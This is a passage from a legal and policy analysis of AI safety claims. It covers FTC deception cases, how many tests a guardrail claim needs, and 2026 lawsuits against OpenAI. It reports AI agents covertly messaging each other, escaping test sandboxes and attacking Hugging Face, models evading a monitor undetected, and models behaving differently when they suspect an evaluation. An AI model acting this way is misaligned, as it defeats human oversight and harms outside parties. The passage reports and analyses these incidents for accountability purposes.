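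In November 2024, the commissioners voted 5–0 for the complaint and an agreed court order. The order lets certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, the kind of relief Chopra had wanted for Zoom's small-business customers. The order also bars Evolv from misrepresenting the results of any testing and any material aspect of the product's performance, including its use of AI, according to the FTC.

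The case closest to a guardrail claim is probably Workado, which advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing put the software's accuracy on general-purpose writing at 53%, little better than chance. Workado had said that the material it used to develop the detector included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that it had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing. A vendor could make the same mistake with a payment agent by testing it on tidy invoices from large suppliers and then selling it to builders who photograph handwritten receipts.

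Under the final order of August 2025, Workado may not advertise the detector's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising* explains that the company must also keep its test data, send customers a notice written by the FTC, and report to the agency every year for four years. Workado may still sell a detector of any accuracy if it describes that accuracy correctly.

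### What evidence would support a guardrail claim

The Workado order does not settle how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The FTC's general factors for substantiation also apply.

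The rate a vendor advertises determines the minimum number of tests it needs. Suppose the vendor runs *n* test payments and every one waits for approval. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. The vendor can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. To support "at least 99.99%", it needs about 30,000 test payments without a failure. After 1,000 clean tests, it could rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 unapproved payments a year. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, the vendor should expect about three failures in 30,000 tests, so it would probably have to advertise slightly less than 99.99%.

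Developers' published results can rest on far fewer tests. Anthropic's Opus 5 was reported to have had no successful attacks against it in 129 scenarios, but if each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. A failure rate measured on randomly chosen payments is also a poor guide to how often a fraudster would succeed, because a fraudster will look for the one kind of request that works and repeat it.

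A model's rate of unsafe behavior depends on the test used to measure it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures Anthropic reported in November 2026 for how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. On this test, the rate for Mythos 5 was about twelve times that of Mythos 5.2, the newest model.

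AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one.

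Anthropic's figure roughly describes how often the model left its sandbox when it had the chance, and AISI's describes how often it escaped undetected when researchers told it to try. The first improved between versions and the second got worse. A vendor that built an agent on Mythos 5.2 could accurately repeat the 3.1% figure with a description of the test. It would have no basis for telling customers that the agent stays in its sandbox 97% of the time, because their tasks and sandboxes would differ from those in the test. This qualification is easily lost, as in the headline *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), which omits the words "in controlled tests" that appear in the article's summary. The FTC would judge an advertisement by what a buyer who read only its headline would understand.

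Like Evolv's scanner, a guardrail has two error rates, because it can miss something dangerous or stop something harmless. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the two versions' safeguards equally strong. Both can be true if the new filters stop fewer harmless requests, but the drop could also mean that they let more dangerous ones through. A company making this kind of claim needs to have measured how many dangerous requests each version let through.

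Some vendors describe what they looked for instead of giving rates. The system card for Opus 5.5 states that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", meaning a way around the safeguards serious enough for its top category. This can be true even if one exists, so the statement's value depends on how hard the company searched. Anthropic's investigation of the four security incidents shows how an honest search can fall short. The company first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It searched about 481 million transcripts only after that, and found no other case as serious.

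Tests by outsiders are more credible, but they also have limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around it. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it hopes to become such an evaluator. Still, the argument applies to the payment agent, because an outside test of the model alone would miss a customer setting that turns approvals off.

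### When the model suspects a test

All of this evidence depends on an agent behaving in a test as it does at work. This is now doubtful, because current models often recognise tests. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. AISI calls this awareness an important limitation of its own work, since a model that recognises an evaluation may change its behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

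The 96% figure counts runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested, whether or not it acted on it. Anthropic's audit tried to measure how often it did act on it. The audit's tools linked the model's sense of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, those choices changed.

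It is not obvious whether a test will understate or overstate how often a model fails. A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is checking will produce a failure rate that is too low, but a model may also behave worse in a test if it decides that nothing there is real. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

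Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the people were simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop. In a legal dispute, a vendor's failed tests would therefore be stronger evidence against it than its successful tests would be in its favour.

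Suppose the payment vendor runs 30,000 simulated payments to invented companies. The model detects that the invoices are artificial and requests approval every time, but it requests approval less reliably for real invoices. The advertised rate would be false, and the vendor's good faith would not excuse it. Whether the vendor also lacked a reasonable basis for the claim would depend partly on what experts expect a careful company to check. AISI and Anthropic have both published warnings about the problem, so a vendor would now struggle to argue that nobody could have known about it.

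The difficulty mainly affects safeguards that depend on the model's judgment. An approval gate in ordinary software holds a payment whether or not the model detects signs of a test, which is one more reason to prefer a gate when making a strong claim. For other safeguards, records of real use are better evidence than tests before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that staged releases, live monitoring and incident handling should matter more than these tests. A trial with 200 customers would give the payment vendor about 100,000 real payments in a year, enough to expect ten failures. But the vendor could not advertise the number until the trial ended.

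### The FTC's position in 2026

The FTC under Chairman Andrew Ferguson has become more reluctant to punish AI companies for what their products might do, but it still pursues false claims. In 2024, the agency obtained a consent order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could generate fake product reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that an unfairness case needs proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and that a company should not be liable just because others could misuse a general tool, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC*.

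On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, finding that the facts alleged did not violate Section 5 and that the order burdened innovation without helping consumers, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. This was the agency's first action under a White House plan that directed it to review existing orders for burdens on AI. Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, interprets the decision as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness. When it announced the decision, the FTC also promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, as quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*.

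The payment vendor could therefore still face a deception case over its advertisement, and the FTC could cite $3 million in losses if it also alleged unfairness. A vendor that has made no misleading claims, and whose equally weak guardrail has not yet failed, faces less risk of FTC action than it did in 2024.

Ferguson's tone changed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he compared agents to tools and criticised companies for describing them in human terms to escape blame. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarises his view: businesses that give software the power to act remain responsible for the results. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now effectively face a federal standard for keeping detailed logs of who authorised each task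 and what limits applied. That conclusion goes rather far, since a speech isn't legally binding, but a company without such logs would struggle to show that its approval step had worked.

Days later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan reports that the inquiry also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety, and that it concerns agents' safety controls, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents got out of their sandboxes. Being investigated does not mean that a company has been accused of wrongdoing. But an evaluator's files may show what a developer knew about a guardrail when it described it to the public, which could matter a great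 deal for both deception and substantiation. The states suing OpenAI could use similar evidence.

### Whether enforcement chills innovation

Critics worry that enforcement will discourage companies from building useful AI. In his Rytr dissent, Ferguson wrote that the industry should have "the space to realize its full potential". The usual reply is that deception law restricts only what a company claims. Evolv may still sell scanners, and the payment vendor may sell an agent that fails once in 10,000 payments if it describes the agent accurately. The evidence to support a claim also doesn't have to be expensive. If each simulated payment cost a dollar, 30,000 would cost about 0.1% of the vendor's $24 million in revenue, though testing by skilled attackers would cost more.

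The reply is convincing when the FTC challenges a specific statement, but weaker when the agency infers a broad promise from general marketing. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which AI developers would probably be deceiving users if they steered a model's answers towards goals that users did not expect, on the theory that users expect accuracy from a product advertised as helpful. In *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement and would let the government control what chatbots say. He supports the Workado case, so his objection is to how the FTC decides that a company has made a claim. If the agency can read a promise about design into the word "helpful", it is regulating the design as well as the advertising. A guardrail case based on an explicit promise such as "no payment leaves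 without approval" would not have that problem.

Enforcement may also discourage disclosure. Publishing a failure rate gives regulators and customers a number to check, so a vendor takes much less risk by publishing nothing. Vendors already publish no such figure for most products in the AI Agent Index.

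## The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI over agent and chatbot safety

The FTC's challenges to AI claims have so far concerned products that customers bought. In 2026 states and nonprofits sued OpenAI over harder issues, including an attack by agents the company was testing internally. California filed the most important of these suits on November 16. OpenAI admits that the attack happened, but no court has decided whether the company broke the law. Its formal response to California is not due before mid-December, since defendants in the state's courts normally have 30 days to answer a complaint.

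### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products, because the test can't measure how dangerous a model is if the model refuses to attack anything. The models worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service that had its own limited internet connection.

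OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs of trouble to May. During training, agents used the package service to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it went offline, but the managers who handled the outage did not know that agents had been using it to communicate. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By July 8, the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and one another.

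The agents then searched outside services for solutions to the test and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research prototype that it never meant to release. The commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answers they needed, but public documents about ExploitGym suggested that the test also checked the method behind each answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI concludes that the agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks was one cause of the break-in.

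Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its July 16 disclosure, quoted in Cyber Daily, described "many thousands of individual actions" by an autonomous system running on an unknown language model. Citing the state's complaint, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* (Arntz, 2026) reports that about 700 agents carried out some 17,600 actions and that Hugging Face's security team worked full-time for two weeks on repairs. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, so the agents averaged nearly five actions a minute, far too many for a person to approve one at a time.

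California and OpenAI give different accounts of how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. In OpenAI's published account, a security alert led it to start an investigation on July 19. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified that company. If the published account is right, OpenAI's monitoring did eventually work, but an alert about its own systems roughly a week after the break-in would be a weak defence of a promise of constant oversight.

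### The statements that California calls misleading

California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it constantly monitored its model tests and ran them in sandboxes strong enough to keep the models from escaping and causing damage. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state bases its claim about monitoring partly on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. California also objects to OpenAI's repeated assurances of appropriate safeguards, which are vaguer and harder to disprove.

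A promise that models cannot escape is close to an absolute claim, so the escape is strong evidence against it. But the exact wording will matter. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the attack, it still called the test environment "highly isolated", but in the same sentence it mentioned the package service the models had used to escape. The state would have an easier case against an earlier statement that promised isolation without mentioning that exception.

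The monitoring promise concerns OpenAI's procedures, so California could prove it false even if no agent had ever escaped. Arntz reports the allegation that OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not check the models' reasoning live in the relevant training and test environments. That reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do, contained plain warnings. During the attack, one agent's reasoning included the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI could reply that it monitored other things, such as unusual use of login details, which triggered the July 19 alert. The court would then have to decide what a reasonable reader takes "continuous monitoring" to mean.

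The timing of each statement will also matter. OpenAI may have believed a statement about secure sandboxes when it published it, but the statement became harder to defend after late May, when staff saw agents reaching the internet. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" such signs, and OpenAI's own report confirms several of them.

OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This admission is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counted as a loss of control, which could be anything from opening a forbidden web page to taking over another company's servers. In late July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. California's list of later discoveries includes intrusions into foreign government databases holding health information and an attack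 in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

The state says OpenAI has refused to describe all the incidents and has answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The missing details could decide part of the deception claim. If many of the 80 incidents came before OpenAI's assurances, they would suggest the company knew its sandboxes leaked when it praised them.

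### What the state must prove under the UCL

Under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state needs to prove only that a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" has a much broader meaning here than in ordinary fraud law. The California Supreme Court held in *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983) that a statement qualifies if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The attorney general does not have to show that OpenAI meant to mislead, that anyone believed the statement, or that anyone lost money. This test is close to the FTC's.

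A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it breaks another law, and the UCL gives the state a further way to punish that violation. California says OpenAI did not follow its own policies. Breaking an internal policy is not in itself illegal, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The state could also rely on nuisance law or an anti-hacking statute.

The meaning of "unfair" is less settled. Some California courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, some apply the FTC's test of substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and some ask whether the practice conflicts with the policy behind a particular statute. The FTC's test would be harder for the state to meet, because the main victim was a business and OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data. Weighing harm against usefulness would suit California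 better, since the court could count the damage to Hugging Face.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted people who saw a misleading statement, 10,000 readers would bring the maximum to $50 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, a California appeals court counted misleading communications and upheld penalties of about $302 million. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI far more than a claim based on the incidents.

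California is seeking penalties, profits, and a court order on how the company tests its models. The order could be the most important result because it could require engineering work as well as more careful wording, as with Zoom. A judge would decide the UCL claim without a jury.

### Public nuisance

California's other main claim, public nuisance, does not depend on anything OpenAI said. A public nuisance is an interference with a community's health, comfort or use of its property, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. It must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about street gangs, the California Supreme Court required the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. A court decides whether it is unreasonable by comparing the seriousness of the harm with the social value of the conduct. The state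 must also prove that the defendant's conduct caused the interference.

As Arntz explains, California applies the old idea of nuisance to people's ability to use their computer systems safely. The closest precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million to pay for removing the hazard. The case shows that California nuisance law can apply to modern industrial risks, and that what the defendant knew can be decisive.

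OpenAI's managers may not have known in early July that agents had escaped in May, but an internal team did. California law generally treats a company as having notice of what its employees should have passed on, so poor internal communication would be a weak defence. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a nuisance judgment against an opioid maker, partly because the company had no control over its drugs after selling them. OpenAI, by contrast, ran the tests on its own systems and could have stopped them at any time.

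The claim still has weak points. Hugging Face is a single company, though many developers use it, and most of the harm California fears has not happened. The state warns of agents interfering with power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and financial institutions (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A court can stop a nuisance before it does damage, but it would want evidence that the damage is likely. The 80 incidents may help show this if enough of them reached outside systems.

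The tests also had a social purpose, because developers need to measure how well their models can hack to know what safeguards the models need. That measurement requires turning some safeguards off. California's best answer is that OpenAI should have isolated the models more strongly when it weakened their refusals, but failed to do so.

Finally, OpenAI can argue that little remains for a court to fix. It has restricted access to the prototype, and it says it is building more isolated sandboxes, limiting internet access and spending much more on monitoring the models' reasoning. The state will probably reply that OpenAI is still running tests. Headwaters Wire, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1. Six days is a short time to rebuild a test environment, although OpenAI had been working on the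 problem since July.

### Whom the statements could have misled

In most deception cases, the company harms the same people it misleads. For example, a customer buys a payment agent because the vendor promises an approval step, then loses money when the agent skips it. Hugging Face, however, did not buy anything from OpenAI in reliance on its sandboxes, and the agents would still have attacked if OpenAI had written that its sandboxes sometimes leak.

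This does not defeat the UCL claim, because the attorney general does not have to prove reliance. The state does need to identify an audience to whom the statements mattered, most obviously OpenAI's paying customers. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a UCL suit over Nike's statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike had made the statements to keep customers, even though they were not about the shoes themselves. OpenAI's descriptions of its research practices look similar, because some customers may prefer a developer that tests its models safely, even if the tests never affect the product they use.

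California probably has its best chance of winning on the monitoring statements, because it can compare a promised procedure with OpenAI's records and the law on misleading statements is well settled. But that deception claim covers very little of the damage to Hugging Face, and if California won only on it, OpenAI could comply with a narrow order by describing its tests more modestly. A nuisance claim fits the damage much better and would give a court a direct reason to order stronger isolation, but the court would have to extend an old doctrine to computer networks.

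### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told reporters that California's suit appears to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also described OpenAI's efforts to understand the problem as extensive and transparent. There is some support for this, since OpenAI published a detailed report, had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of the attack, and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour independently.

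Other developers have had similar problems, including Anthropic, whose models got into outside systems during four security tests. But a prosecutor does not have to sue every offender. Common industry practice can matter in a negligence case, but it does not make a false statement true. And if every major lab had identified the danger, OpenAI can hardly call the attack unforeseeable. California says it was "entirely foreseeable".

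The reply is stronger on remedies. A court order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, which could keep testing more cheaply and with less isolation. Pusateri said OpenAI wants practical safety standards for the whole industry. A legislature can set those more easily than a judge hearing a case against one company.

### Why hacking law fits agents badly

California could have treated the attack as a computer crime, which is what it most resembles. One difficulty is that hacking statutes that require intent fit agents badly, as Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the US Senate in testimony. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and even its provision on accidental damage requires intentional access. California's hacking statute requires a person to act knowingly.

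Prosecutors can look for a human hacker's intent in messages and search histories. In the Hugging Face attack, the nearest equivalent is the agents' reasoning. If an employee had written that an intrusion was arguably unauthorised and then gone ahead, prosecutors would have had excellent evidence. But an agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit the crime, and its text does not show what anyone at OpenAI intended. The employees intended to run a test in which, as KQED puts it, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers.

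A prosecutor could try to treat the agents' actions as the company's own. Companies are liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, but courts attribute a human employee's state of mind to the employer, and software has no state of mind that the law recognises. Alternatively, the prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's staff knew that more intrusions were almost certain and carried on. The warnings from late May would support this argument, but noticing that agents had reached the internet falls short of knowing that they would attack Hugging Face. The argument would get stronger with each incident, because a company that had lost control of its agents 80 times would find it much harder to claim that the next escape was unexpected.

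Intent requirements keep people out of prison for entering the wrong computer system by mistake, which happens often. But they also mean that a company whose agent causes the same damage as a criminal hacker may not have committed the crime. The UCL and nuisance claims partly fill this gap because neither requires California to prove that OpenAI meant to attack anyone. The caption of California's complaint cites only those two laws.

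### The other suits over agents

On September 29, seven weeks before California sued, a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. This claim is about OpenAI's conduct and doesn't require a misleading statement. The hardest part to prove is that OpenAI knew, because its own report says that one team had seen the warning signs but the people responding to the July outage had not understood them.

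Four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the UCL on November 12, seeking a court order against all five. They list incidents including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. They cite news reports linking the false police report and the Georgia incident to Anthropic's models. By suing five developers, the nonprofits avoid the complaint that they are singling one out, but they will need separate evidence against each company.

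Private plaintiffs also face obstacles under the UCL that the attorney general does not. They must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time responding to a threat to its mission, as long as the work was not just preparation for the lawsuit. A nonprofit that has already spent money responding to unsafe AI might therefore qualify. Private plaintiffs who challenge a safety claim must also prove that it was false or misleading, since in California they generally cannot win just by showing that the company lacked evidence for it.

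More states may sue. In August, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the attack and wrote that the company may have violated consumer-protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The FTC is also investigating.

### The suits over ChatGPT

Other government suits concern what ChatGPT said to its users. Florida sued on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company and putting children at risk. Under Florida's deceptive-practices statute, courts must give weight to the FTC's interpretations, so the test for a misleading safety claim should be familiar. The state also calls ChatGPT a defective product. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue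 OpenAI*, it is unclear whether Florida's theories will survive in court, because product liability law developed for physical goods and a chatbot's output varies with every conversation.

Eight more states sued in October, claiming that ChatGPT harms children, according to The Straits Times. British Columbia has sued over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. As reported, the province's claim is that OpenAI did not pass on information it had, rather than that it advertised a safeguard that did not work.

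Reliance is often easier to prove in chatbot cases than in agent cases, because the people at risk are often OpenAI's own users, who may have seen its safety claims and relied on them. Causation is harder to prove, because the harm usually depends on a person's decision and OpenAI can argue that the user, or someone else, was the real cause. In the Hugging Face case, the agents carried out the attack themselves, but their victim had not relied on OpenAI's promises. If a court in Florida rules that a general assurance of safety is specific enough to be deceptive, California could use that reasoning against OpenAI's statements about its sandboxes. A ruling on whether ChatGPT's conversations harmed a child would help California much less.

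## Safety statements to regulators, investors and government buyers

Vendors also describe their guardrails to regulators, investors and government buyers. State law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety documents, companies that sell shares must disclose their risks to investors, and federal agencies buy software on written assurances about its security. An honest mistake is no defence under the FTC's test for deception. Most of the laws that protect these other audiences take some account of what the company knew, but several can cost it far more than a first FTC case.

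| Audience | Rule | State of mind | Who enforces it | What the company may pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State regulators and the public | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York, up to $3 million after the first |
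| Investors generally | Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act: no material misstatements in connection with share trading | Intent or recklessness | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors | Penalties and profits to the SEC; losses to investors |
| Buyers in a share offering | Section 11 of the Securities Act: no material misstatements in the offering document | None needed for the company | Investors | The fall in the share's value from the price paid, up to the offering price |
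| Federal agencies as customers | False Claims Act: no false claims for government money | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness | Justice Department; whistleblowers | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty per claim |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If a frontier developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon,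 carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

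SB 53's exception covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable. Suppose a large developer writes that its monitoring would detect a model trying to break out of a test, and a model then breaks out unnoticed. The developer would not be liable under SB 53 if careful testing had supported the statement, though it might still be liable under consumer law. Its managers' sincere belief in the statement would not be enough if nobody had tested the monitoring.

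SB 53 covers few companies and few claims. It does not cover the payment vendor in the earlier example, which earns $24 million a year and has not trained a frontier model, and a misdirected payment of $30,000 is not a catastrophe. OpenAI would not break this law by wrongly promising that an agent always asks before buying groceries. The computing threshold also excludes any model that develops dangerous abilities with less computing, though the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

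Only large developers can face the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or no more than 0.2% of their annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk still breaks the law, but the attorney general could try to use the Unfair Competition Law against it instead. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill. The EU's AI Act is harsher, because the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving misleading information in answer to a formal request, even through carelessness.

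Large developers can also owe the penalty without making a false statement if they fail to follow their own framework or to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Most of the law's categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents did get around controls, but lawyers could argue about whether they deceived OpenAI and whether a test of hacking ability was designed to elicit an escape.

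### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same ban on misleading statements and the same good-faith exception as SB 53, and nearly the same definitions. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

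The New York law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires only a description of their approach. New York is also setting up an office, funded by large developers, within its financial regulator to receive the reports. The law gives private plaintiffs no right to sue over violations.

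### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the release as the first the company treated as having "High capability" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models against deception, sabotage of safety research and concealment of abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

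OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. But it also conceded, according to Fortune, that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. There, OpenAI wrote that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods.

The timing weakens this defence, because a company that explains its rule in the same document that announces the product can choose whichever reading the product satisfies. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. OpenAI's best argument is probably that its reading was reasonable and held in good faith. That would protect it against a charge of making a misleading statement, but not if a court decided that it had failed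 to follow its framework, because the good-faith exception doesn't cover that violation.

The allegation has not led to any known penalty. After the Hugging Face attack, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest danger level. Calvin said that this level required OpenAI to have certain safeguards in place before it continued development. SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally, so the prototype would not be exempt just because OpenAI never released it. But Xinhua reported only Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance claims in the lawsuit California filed in November.

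The dispute shows a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves, which is that a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* goes further, arguing that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts. But the law requires a framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises the developer's risk assessments, so companies can't avoid the subject entirely, though they can be less specific about it.

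### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

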